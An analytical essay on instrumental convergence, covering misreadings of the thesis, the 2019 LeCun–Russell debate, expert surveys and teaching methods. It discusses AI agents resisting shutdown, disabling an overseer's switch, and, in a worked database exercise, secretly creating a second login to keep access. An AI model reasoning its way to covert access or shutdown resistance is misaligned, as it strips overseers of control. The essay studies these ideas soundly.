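Experts sometimes talk as if instrumental convergence held for every goal. Stuart Russell told Vanity Fair that a machine given "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, and Hinton's derivation begins with "any sufficiently intelligent agent". A robot whose only goal is to be off is an exception to both. Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat one such exception as a refutation. Asking either side to name a goal that would make the agent do the opposite, and to say how much that exception changes, can reveal the mistake.

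The fact that most goals favour staying on is useful when we know nothing about a system's goals, but reliable evidence about those goals should replace it. Yudkowsky's valued oak tree illustrates this. Suppose 95 out of 100 landowners would fell an old oak if the timber price were high enough. You would be right to bet that a stranger will fell theirs at that price. If you then learn that this owner planted the tree with a daughter who has since died, the 95% figure is almost no help in predicting what they will do.

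The thesis also covers only agents, meaning systems that choose actions for their consequences. Sora, a program that turns descriptions into videos, is not one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out to Quanta Magazine that nobody expects Sora to guard itself against shutdown while it makes a video, which is true and consistent with the thesis.

Mitchell's other example is harder to answer. A person asked for a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the world's resources. The derivation is partly consistent with this, because extra resources add little to a short errand. But Mitchell also rejects the assumption that an intelligent system works by picking whatever best serves a goal, which is a disagreement with the thesis rather than a misreading of it.

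### "It will never give up anything useful"

The LessWrong entry describes an imaginary spectator who watches a chess program and predicts that it won't sacrifice a pawn, even for checkmate. The spectator reasons that a program without a drive to protect its pawns would have lost them all by now. In fact, the program protects pawns because that usually helps it win, and it sacrifices one when that gives it a better chance of checkmate.

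Someone might say of an AI agent, "It handed back its spare servers, so it can't be seeking resources." A question that reveals the misreading is what the agent would do if giving up the servers served its goal better than keeping them. In the entry's example, a paperclip maximiser wouldn't tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal, at least until the factory had made all the paperclips it was going to make.

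Valuing resources for their own sake would interfere with a machine's goal of making paperclips. Suppose a kilo of steel makes 1,000 paperclips, and the designers add a bonus that makes each kilo in storage worth 1,200 paperclips to the machine. The machine then does best by storing all its steel and making no paperclips.

Once we understand this, we may be tempted to explain whatever the agent does after the fact, as resource acquisition if it keeps its servers or as a clever sacrifice if it hands them back. As with the Hugging Face break-in, we have to say beforehand what we expect, in this case when the agent would give the servers back.

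### "If every mind would want it, it must be worth wanting"

Somebody might argue that because any advanced civilisation would expand and learn, expansion and knowledge must be the purpose of life. But convergence only implies that they are useful for many goals, good or bad, just as a hospital and a torture chamber both need electricity. One question that reveals the misreading is whether the person would still want expansion and knowledge if they led to nothing else. They may well say yes, but then their reason for wanting them doesn't come from convergence.

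The LessWrong entry gives the example of a convergent strategy of inventing better technology early rather than late. This is a feature of good plans, but it would be a very odd final goal.

People also use convergence to debunk values they already have. They argue that because curiosity leads us to useful information, gathering information may be its true purpose, and we are confused to enjoy curiosity for its own sake. Yudkowsky rejects this too. Curiosity helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but that doesn't make passing on genes its true purpose, and the same goes for gathering information.

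Convergence doesn't make something bad either. An AI that wanted a galaxy full of happy people would need energy, just as a paperclip maximiser would. Some people think we should use the matter in distant stars because it could support lives worth living and will otherwise go to waste. That ethical argument depends on the value of those lives rather than on convergence.

### "So the next model will try to escape"

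The opposite misreading, "Today's models do what they're told, so the thesis is wrong," is just as common. To reveal either misreading, one can ask what the speaker knows about how this particular system was made and whether learning more would change the forecast.

The instrumental convergence thesis describes a large range of possible agents, and developers might deliberately build an exception, such as a system with a limited task and a penalty for side effects. To forecast what a laboratory's system will do, we need to know how likely the developers are to want such an exception, to try to build it if they want it, and to succeed if they try. We can't derive these probabilities from the thesis. If they are 90, 80 and 50 percent, for example, the chance that the developers build an exception is 36 percent.

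The LessWrong entry also makes a claim about actual systems, that the learning algorithms of 2016 didn't seem advanced enough to show the predicted behaviour. That claim no longer describes AI, but the thesis doesn't depend on it.

People can legitimately use the thesis to make forecasts if they add premises. Yudkowsky and Soares say it allows "relatively easy calls" about what a superintelligence would do in practice, but they also rely on other claims, including that current methods can produce a huge variety of goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. Arepo's complaint about murkiness applies to anyone who makes a bold forecast and, when it fails, says "it was only about possible agents". If forecasters write down the extra premises with the forecast, a failure shows that at least one of them was wrong.

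### LeCun and Russell in 2019

A public argument among leading AI researchers contains both misreadings and real disagreements. It began in September 2019 with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because of how humans evolved. In their view, AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection, and intelligence alone does not create a drive to dominate. The article gives orangutans as an example of clever animals that live largely alone, and suggests that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

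The objection that AI has no built-in drive to survive or gain power is a reasonable reply to films about vengeful robots. It doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which claims that an AI could seek survival and power because they help it achieve other goals.

In a Facebook thread preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a small model in which an agent gets its only reward from fetching coffee. A human in the model has some chance, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the agent any hatred or survival instinct.

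Russell's conclusion holds if pressing the button has no downside, but otherwise a small enough chance of shutdown isn't worth preventing. Zador made a similar objection, asking why killing the human would be the optimal solution when other people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right that the model needs no emotions, but its best policy may not be the best one in the real world, as Zador argued.

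Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This refuted the narrow prediction that the robot would murder the human, but it was an example of the broader prediction that the robot would prevent its own shutdown. Russell said a robot preventing shutdown was one of the things he wanted to avoid.

LeCun insisted that he understood the argument, and most of his replies support that. He observed that the robot's self-preservation disappears once it has delivered the coffee, as the derivation predicts. His main point was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared safeguards to the brakes we build into cars, which would kill people without them. If the safeguards failed, he expected that a second machine built only to stop the first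 would win, given similar computing resources.

One of his remarks does look like a misreading. He said that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hard-wired objectives, because otherwise orangutans would try to dominate others. But the strength of an instrumental reason depends on what is at stake. If the coffee robot is certain to lose the coffee unless it protects its switch, protecting the switch is worth as much to it as the coffee. Orangutans may not try to dominate others simply because they have little to gain from it.

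The remaining disagreement was mostly about what people would build. Russell said the field already builds machines with the wrong objectives, such as social media systems that maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He saw this as ordinary correction of the kind societies make through laws. Russell thought it showed that a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, and was fortunate to be able to reset it.

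LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to change a machine's objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building very powerful systems whose objectives were bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Goal preservation is one way a system could become un-modifiable. LeCun expected people to keep control because they can physically modify a machine's firmware. Whether that would still work on a very capable agent is an engineering question.

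Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem while Russell was not. A 0.1 percent chance of losing all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives. People can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to take the risk.

Alexander Turner complains in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* (2021) that the thread could disorient a newcomer. He thinks the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, or how likely an agent is to learn to seek power. His complaint is fair, because Russell described one environment in which pressing the button is certainly optimal, Zador said that killing all humans would almost never be optimal, and neither explained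 how to get from such cases to a probability for real systems.

In 2019 LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, which is no longer true now that agents plan and carry out long tasks with tools. He has also described the safeguards he wants. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he favors hard-wired guardrails, including empathy, subservience to humans, and simple rules such as not running people over. His proposed architecture has a module for basic drives, which might include feeling good about having a full energy supply. His design could therefore give a machine a built-in desire for energy for its own sake, which instrumental convergence doesn't require. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* discusses this module and disputes that the design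 is safe.

Interviewed for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what they were asked and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". If he is right about the sandboxes, one of the leading companies apparently failed to build decent safeguards. This counts against his 2019 argument, in which he assumed that people clever enough to build powerful machines would also build decent safeguards for them.

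### An exercise: a database and a Friday deadline

A company gives an AI agent one job, to keep a customer database available. It is Monday, and the agent has $200 to spend and access to the company's systems until Friday evening. What does instrumental convergence lead you to expect?

Somebody who has memorised the list of instrumental goals might answer: "The agent will want to preserve itself, protect its goal and acquire resources. So it will resist shutdown, look for more money and stop its access from expiring." Some of this may turn out to be true. But the answer includes nothing about what could go wrong with a database, and with a few words changed it would apply equally to the chess robot.

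A reasoned answer starts with the database, which could become unavailable because a disk fills up, a server fails or an update goes wrong. The agent therefore has reasons to want spare capacity, tested backups, early warning of faults and somebody who can make repairs. The agent's own survival matters only because it can make repairs. A shutdown on Tuesday would put the database at risk if nobody else could make them, but would matter much less once the agent had automated them.

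The same reasoning applies to the money. Suppose a larger disk costs $60 and prevents 8 hours of downtime, a support contract costs $100 and prevents 6, and a standby server costs $120 and prevents 5. With $200, the agent does best to buy the disk and the contract, which leaves $40. Another $80 would let it add the server, but another $50 would not be enough. It therefore has a reason to ask for $80, but once it has all three, it has no reason to want more money unless it finds something else worth buying.

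Whether the agent tries to keep its access past Friday depends on when its job ends. If only downtime before Friday evening counts, longer access is useless to it, just as staying on is useless to a robot that has delivered its coffee. Suppose the following four weeks count too, and the agent expects 40 hours of downtime in that period if nobody looks after the database, but 4 hours if it keeps its access.

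| What the agent does about Friday | Expected downtime over the next four weeks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 hours |
| Asks for an extension, with an even chance of getting one | 22 hours |
| Secretly creates a second login, with a 25 percent chance that somebody finds it, removes it and takes the database offline for 24 hours | 19 hours |
| Automates the repairs and hands over to a colleague | 6 hours |

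With these numbers, the best plan is an orderly handover, so it would be wrong to predict that the agent will secretly create a login. But if there is no colleague, automation isn't possible and the company has refused an extension, the agent must choose between 40 hours of downtime without the login and 19 with it. It will then create the login, unless it considers breaking the rules worse than 21 hours of downtime.

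This reasoning assumes that the agent knows about the deadline, chooses actions for their effect on availability, and cares about what happens after Friday. The agent's reason to prolong its access disappears if the job ends on Friday or somebody else can do the repairs equally well. If the agent respected the access rules strongly enough, it would still have that reason, but its respect for the rules would outweigh it.

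The item about the agent protecting its goal needs the most care. If a manager gives the agent a different job on Wednesday, the agent has a reason to object only if it judges the change by what happens to the database. If Rhyss is right, rationality alone doesn't determine whether it judges the change that way, so we would need to know how this agent works.

To test the prediction, we could run the agent 100 times with a competent colleague taking over on Friday and 100 times with nobody taking over, and make downtime after Friday count in both versions. If the agent wants access as a means to its job, it should try to extend that access more often when nobody is taking over. Equal rates would count against this explanation and suggest a habit or an instruction instead, such as a maintenance checklist item to renew any login about to expire. We could also leave the payroll system, which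 is no use for running the database, within the agent's reach. If the agent took that access just as readily, it would not be choosing means to its job.

The same change of facts can be used to test people. If we tell both of them that a colleague will take over on Friday and ask again, the person who reasoned it out will withdraw the prediction about access but still expect the agent to buy the disk, while the person who recited the list will probably give the same answer as before.

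## Why the idea is hard to absorb and what may help

Someone who recites the list of subgoals would say they know about instrumental convergence, and so would someone who works them out from the database. Surveys of AI researchers don't distinguish the two, because the questions are about whether respondents know the term or accept the argument. The surveys do show how many experts have come across the idea and what the doubters object to.

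### A survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Of these, 111 replied. Two thirds were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

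| Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never heard of it, or only heard of it | 63% |
| Know a little (the remainder) | 16% |
| Know a fair amount, or know it well | 21% |

The abstract mistakenly gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term. In the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Some of the 63 percent had also heard of it, but the published figures don't show how many.

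Not knowing a term is also weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. In the same survey, 43 percent of respondents had either never heard of "empirical risk minimization" or only heard of the term. It means choosing a model's settings to minimize its average error on the training examples, which many of those respondents presumably do in their work. Similarly, someone could have worked out that a robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off without knowing the philosophers' name for the argument.

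About half of the respondents (51 percent) agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". Field lists this among the points of consensus and notes that most participants were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". But the wording is close to the misreading that an AI would need a survival instinct. Someone who thinks that clever machines come to fear death would agree with the statement, while someone who has followed the coffee robot's reasoning might well disagree, because the robot acquires a reason to stay on but no drive. Others would agree because they use "drive" in Omohundro's looser sense. We therefore can't infer from the 51 percent figure how many respondents understood the idea.

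Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (a correlation of −0.30) or that people overstate catastrophic risks (−0.23). Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety may come from unfamiliarity with the research. That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. The few safety researchers in the sample could alone account for much of the correlations, because they know the vocabulary and are far more worried than the other respondents.

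In a small experiment within the survey, each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same statements before and after. One passage came from an essay in which Stuart Russell states the convergence argument in a sentence, and another was an ordinary news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the passages did not differ significantly in their effect. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we might have expected Russell's passage to change opinions more. However, only 87 people got that far, or about 22 per passage, so only a large difference would have been detectable. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of what learning the argument would do.

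### What 97 researchers said when someone explained it

*Interviews* (Gates, 2022) gives a better view of people's reasoning. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them picked at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Since many would not know the idea, Gates explained it using the example of an AI that runs a company. The AI notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. Humans must approve its plans and want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some information. Gates pointed out that nobody had given this AI a survival function, then asked the researchers about the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, "and this is dangerous".

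At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 91 people who answered called the argument valid and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 said both. Some of them may have changed their minds as they talked. Others may have accepted only half of the argument, because the question combines a claim about incentives with a claim about danger, and a person can consistently believe one without the other.

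The two most common reasons for rejecting the argument were that designers would not give an AI an objective that caused this problem, and that people or other AIs would oversee it. LeCun gave much the same reasons in 2019. Both reasons are about what people will build and how well they will supervise it. They are compatible with the claim that being switched off would get in the way of most goals, so a researcher who gave one of them may have understood the idea.

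The AI in Gates's example leaves information out of its memo because somebody is overseeing it. A researcher who answers "there will be oversight" may have noticed this and believe that the overseers will be good enough to catch the omission, or may not have noticed that oversight is part of the problem. Counting answers as "valid" or "invalid" doesn't separate these two cases, but asking the researcher what the AI would do about its overseers could.

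Only 41 percent of the researchers had heard of AI alignment, and those who had were slightly more likely to accept the argument about incentives. But prior knowledge wasn't essential. Gates also asked about a related argument, that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and 30 people who had never heard of alignment accepted it after a short explanation.

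About five months later, Gates asked most of the researchers whether the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said yes, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work. Among researchers who had accepted the argument about incentives, 11 percent reported a new action, compared with about 19 percent of everyone else. None of those who had said they might be interested in alignment research reported a new action. The numbers are tiny and the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign here that agreeing with the argument leads people to use it.

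There was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" could be in either direction. One person, who knew who had said what, also did most of the classifying of answers. A more serious limitation is that Gates finished the interviews before ChatGPT existed. Some of the researchers who weren't interested in alignment work said they would need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Field also published before the shutdown tests and the Hugging Face break-in, in January 2025. Researchers who asked for examples could now see several.

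### Possible reasons why people don't absorb it

Neither study tested why the idea is hard to absorb. Writers have suggested several explanations, and psychologists have good evidence for some of the general tendencies behind them. But in every case, the claim that the tendency makes this particular idea hard to absorb is conjecture.

One suggested reason the idea is hard to absorb is that human goals come with unstated limits. If a colleague asks you for a coffee, you know without being told that you shouldn't push in front of a wheelchair user to get it. When people imagine a robot with the goal of fetching coffee, they may supply the same limits without noticing, and conclude that the robot would obviously leave its off switch alone. Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman found something similar in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), when they asked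 people whether various actions were possible in a given situation. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to say that immoral actions were impossible than people who had time to think.

If the same thing happens here, the error would occur when someone lists the available actions. Someone who never lists "disable the switch" will never calculate its value. The intuition isn't always wrong, though. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up many of our unstated limits from it, as GPT-4o seemed to when Thorstad asked it about curing cancer. But it is a mistake to assume a model has these limits without checking.

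A second explanation is that people readily attribute minds to things that don't have them. In *An experimental study of apparent behavior* (1944), Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one of the students described the shapes as living things, usually people, with one triangle chasing or bullying the others. The same habit may make it hard to picture a robot guarding its off switch without imagining that it fears death.

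This could produce both believers and sceptics, depending on whether people find the fear plausible in a machine. Some written comments in Field's survey fit this pattern. Asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate us, as in the movies. Another wrote that language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Both may be right, but neither comment affects an argument about agents that pursue a goal somebody has given them.

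We can also easily overrate how well we can explain something. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday objects such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks, and then to write out, step by step, how some of them work. Most people then lowered their ratings. The effect was much weaker for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and for the plots of films. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that we usually know when we have forgotten a capital, and we have plenty of practice at retelling films, but we rarely have to explain a lock and have no clear sign of when an explanation is complete.

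We seem likely to overestimate how well we understand instrumental convergence, as people do with how a lock works but much less with facts such as the names of capital cities. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" feels like a complete explanation of why a robot would resist shutdown. We notice the gaps only when we have to say what the shutdown would prevent, what the robot would have to give up to avoid it, and why it doesn't simply ask for two more minutes.

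Later experiments are a reason for caution about what this would achieve. In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain how various policies would work. People became less confident that they understood the policies, and their opinions became more moderate. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments for *Asking people to explain complex policies does not increase political moderation* (2021), confidence fell again but opinions did not change. Asking somebody to explain the coffee robot may well show them that they understand it less than they thought, but we shouldn't count on it to change their view of AI risk in either direction.

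Yudkowsky's explanation is about schools. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), he describes being proud, at nine, of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. He had learned that the word "wave" earned approval, but later discovered that he'd had no idea what physicists meant by it. A companion essay, *Fake Explanations* (2007), describes a physics teacher who shows students a metal plate that is cooler on the side facing a hot radiator than on the far side. The students suggest convection and unusual metals, but the teacher has turned the plate round. Their suggestions would have fitted the opposite result just as well, so they explained nothing.

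The phrase "instrumental convergence" can work the same way. An agent asks for more servers, somebody says "instrumental convergence", and everyone accepts that as an explanation. Even reference works can omit the qualifications that give the phrase its meaning. The EA Forum's entry first attributes the shared goals to "a broad class of advanced AI systems", but its next sentence describes them as goals towards which "all intelligent agents" would converge. The second version is false, but a student who memorises it will probably be told it is right.

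Professional habits may also matter. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, whom Field quotes, contrasts two approaches to AI safety. An engineering approach starts from failures in existing systems, while a philosophical one reasons about very advanced systems and accepts unrealistic thought experiments. Instrumental convergence came from the philosophical approach. Engineers who have seen many elegant arguments fail when applied to real software may be slow to act on one about a robot and a cup of coffee, and their caution is often sensible.

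### Perhaps the idea deserves the resistance

Most of these explanations assume that the idea is sound and that the learner is at fault. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) notes that scientists and policymakers have often blamed public mistrust of a technology on ignorance, an explanation that social research has shown to be flawed. The paper makes this point about the public, but it applies just as well to experts who disagree with other experts.

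Their own survey, which collected 4,260 responses from AI researchers in the summer of 2024, also shows how much the answers depend on the question. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, and a further 4 percent named alignment and control. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The samples differ, but the results don't conflict, because someone can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and still worry more about something else.

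Some of the best-informed people doubt the argument, so unfamiliarity can't explain every objection to it. Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney have all worked through it in more detail than most of its supporters, and none of them thinks it establishes much about takeover without further premises.

Arepo goes further, and thinks the real problem is that some people have absorbed the idea too well. The essay, posted in October 2026, groups instrumental convergence with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had any data, and says that such predictions have seldom come true. Arepo suspects that nobody can repair the definition, but argues that the effective altruism and AI safety communities have still internalised the concept and rely on it heavily, without saying so, when they predict an AI takeover. Arepo worries that this makes effective altruists less useful than they could be,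 and may even do harm by supporting warlike and nationalistic feeling.

The charge of vagueness is partly justified, as Arepo's own summary of the thesis helps to show. Arepo takes it to claim that an AI has to optimise to achieve its goals reliably, and that the best states for arbitrary agents probably don't leave humans in control. Bostrom's thesis mentions neither optimal states nor human control. Arepo is describing something much closer to the takeover claim. If a critic who has spent hundreds of hours reading about AI safety understands the thesis this way, people in the field are probably using "instrumental convergence" to mean several different things.

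But that isn't enough to show that the definition is beyond repair. The usefulness claim is clear enough for Benson-Tilsen and Soares to prove a version of it, and clear enough to be false of particular agents, such as one that wants to be switched off. The vague part is the step from that claim to a forecast. Arepo's comparison with failed predictions has the same weakness. It fits the prediction that machines will overthrow humanity, which is a bold claim made without data. But the usefulness claim is more like "most drivers will need fuel", which people could correctly predict without data.

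Arepo calls the essay's generalisations educated guesses by a non-expert. It is hard to check from surveys whether the safety community relies too heavily on the idea. The safety researchers who answered Field's survey rejected "we can always just turn off our AIs" almost unanimously, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 2.93 for academics. They were only slightly more inclined than everyone else to agree with the statement about drives emerging (3.71 against 3.35). The small gap might mean that they distinguish a drive from a reason, or it might be noise, since the averages suggest that only about seven of them answered.

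Part of the dispute is about the word "internalise". If it means believing an idea and relying on it, a community can internalise an idea too well. If it also means knowing where the idea stops applying, people who predict takeover from the usefulness claim alone have internalised only half of it. Arepo's and Field's complaints are then compatible, since many machine learning researchers have barely heard of the idea, while some people who use it every day have stopped checking its premises.

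A forecasting test could show how much of the problem lies in the concept. One group would be people who can derive subgoals and state the concept's limits, and the other would be people who know only the definition. Each person would forecast the results of an experiment that hasn't been run yet, such as whether agents with a safe exit will try to break out of a sandbox less often than agents without one. If the first group's forecasts mostly agree and are more accurate, the concept contains real information that the second group hasn't learned. If the first group disagree among themselves or do no better, Arepo is right about the concept's value as a guide to behaviour, however well people have learned it.

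### What a course could borrow from physics

*Week 4* of a course run by MIT AI Alignment is one example of how people now teach the subject. By the end, fellows should be able to explain the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence and say why both are central to concerns about advanced AI. The core material includes a 2018 video by Robert Miles, and the further suggestions include work by Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith. The session also covers AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, gradual disempowerment, the concentration of power and a story about how these risks could unfold. None of the listed readings is by Thorstad, Gallow or Tarsney.

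A reading list doesn't show how a session is taught, and a good discussion leader could spend the whole hour on one derivation. But "explain" is an ambiguous objective. A fellow could meet it by quoting Russell's line about the coffee, or by writing out the steps for an unfamiliar agent, which is the exercise that made Rozenblit and Keil's participants notice what they didn't know. The stated aims don't cover the limits of the idea.

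Physics teachers have had this problem for decades and have measured it. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the *Force Concept Inventory*, a multiple-choice test on Newton's laws that needs no calculation. In one question, a heavy truck collides head-on with a small car, and students have to say which exerts the greater force on the other. The forces are equal, by Newton's third law, but many students who can recite that law choose the truck. The test works because its wrong answers are the ones people find natural. When Eric Mazur gave it to students at Harvard, one student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught them or how they really thought about these things.

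More of the usual practice doesn't seem to fix this. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Eunsook Kim and Sung-Jae Pak, 2002) studied 27 Korean students who had solved an average of about 1,500 mechanics problems each. Many still had the familiar misconceptions, and those who had solved more problems understood the concepts hardly any better.

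Richard Hake's *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998) compared ways of teaching, using test results from 6,542 students on 62 courses. Because classes started at different levels, Hake measured how much of the possible improvement each class achieved:

gain = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

A class that goes from 40 to 55 percent has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 0.25. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mostly on lectures and standard problems, gained an average of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students regularly worked on conceptual questions and got immediate feedback from teachers or one another averaged 0.48. Hake did not assign students to courses at random, and teachers who were pleased with their results may have been more likely to submit them. Still, Scott Freeman and colleagues combined 225 studies in *Active learning increases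 student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (2014) and found an effect in the same direction.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom* (Deslauriers and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised experiment at Harvard that compared a polished lecture with a class in which students first solved problems together. Students learned more in the second class but felt that they had learned less. This is a reason not to rely on asking people whether a talk or an interview about AI affected them.

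A similar test for instrumental convergence would use the common misreadings as its wrong answers. One question is rarely enough, because a misreading often gives the right prediction by luck. Suppose an agent is translating a novel due on Friday, and its owners plan to switch it off for ten minutes tonight. It has plenty of time to spare and cares only about delivering the translation on time. Does it have a reason to delay the shutdown?

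| What happens when it restarts | Correct answer | "AIs want to live" | "AIs have no wish to live" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on where it stopped | No | Yes | No |
| It loses all the work it has done, with no time to redo it | Yes | Yes | No |
| It loses the work, but has already delivered the translation | No | Yes | No |

Someone who thinks that machines have no wish to live gets two out of three right and misses the second row. Apart from the one in eight people who would get all three right by guessing, only those who ask how the shutdown would affect the translation will do so. A follow-up question would ask what the agent should do in the second row. The best answer is probably to save its work somewhere else first, and anyone who jumps to sabotage has skipped the other options.

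A class could also start with questions like these instead of a definition. Students would write down a prediction, argue about it with a neighbour and only then hear the reasoning. Mazur teaches physics in much this way. *Peer Instruction* (Catherine Crouch and Mazur, 2001) reports that his class's gain on the *Force Concept Inventory* rose from 0.25 to 0.49 in the first year he used the method instead of ordinary lectures. Whether it works as well for an argument about AI is an open question. Students can check the predictions of Newtonian mechanics with a trolley and a ramp, but a derivation about an imaginary agent has a right answer only once somebody has fixed the assumptions.

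Field's randomised readings and Gates's follow-up emails both measured what people believed, not what they could do. A comment on *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive guide to the debate, suggests recording how readers' answers change over time, but that would also measure agreement. A proper trial would randomly assign students to a good lecture or to practice at deriving subgoals, then test both groups on unfamiliar agents, immediately and again a few months later. It would need more people than Field had, about 64 in each group, to have a good chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups.

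The marking of such a test has to keep understanding separate from agreement, so that Thorstad and Yudkowsky could both get full marks. If the students who did best were as divided about takeover as those two are, that would suggest that the disagreement lies in the extra premises, and that better teaching of instrumental convergence won't settle it.
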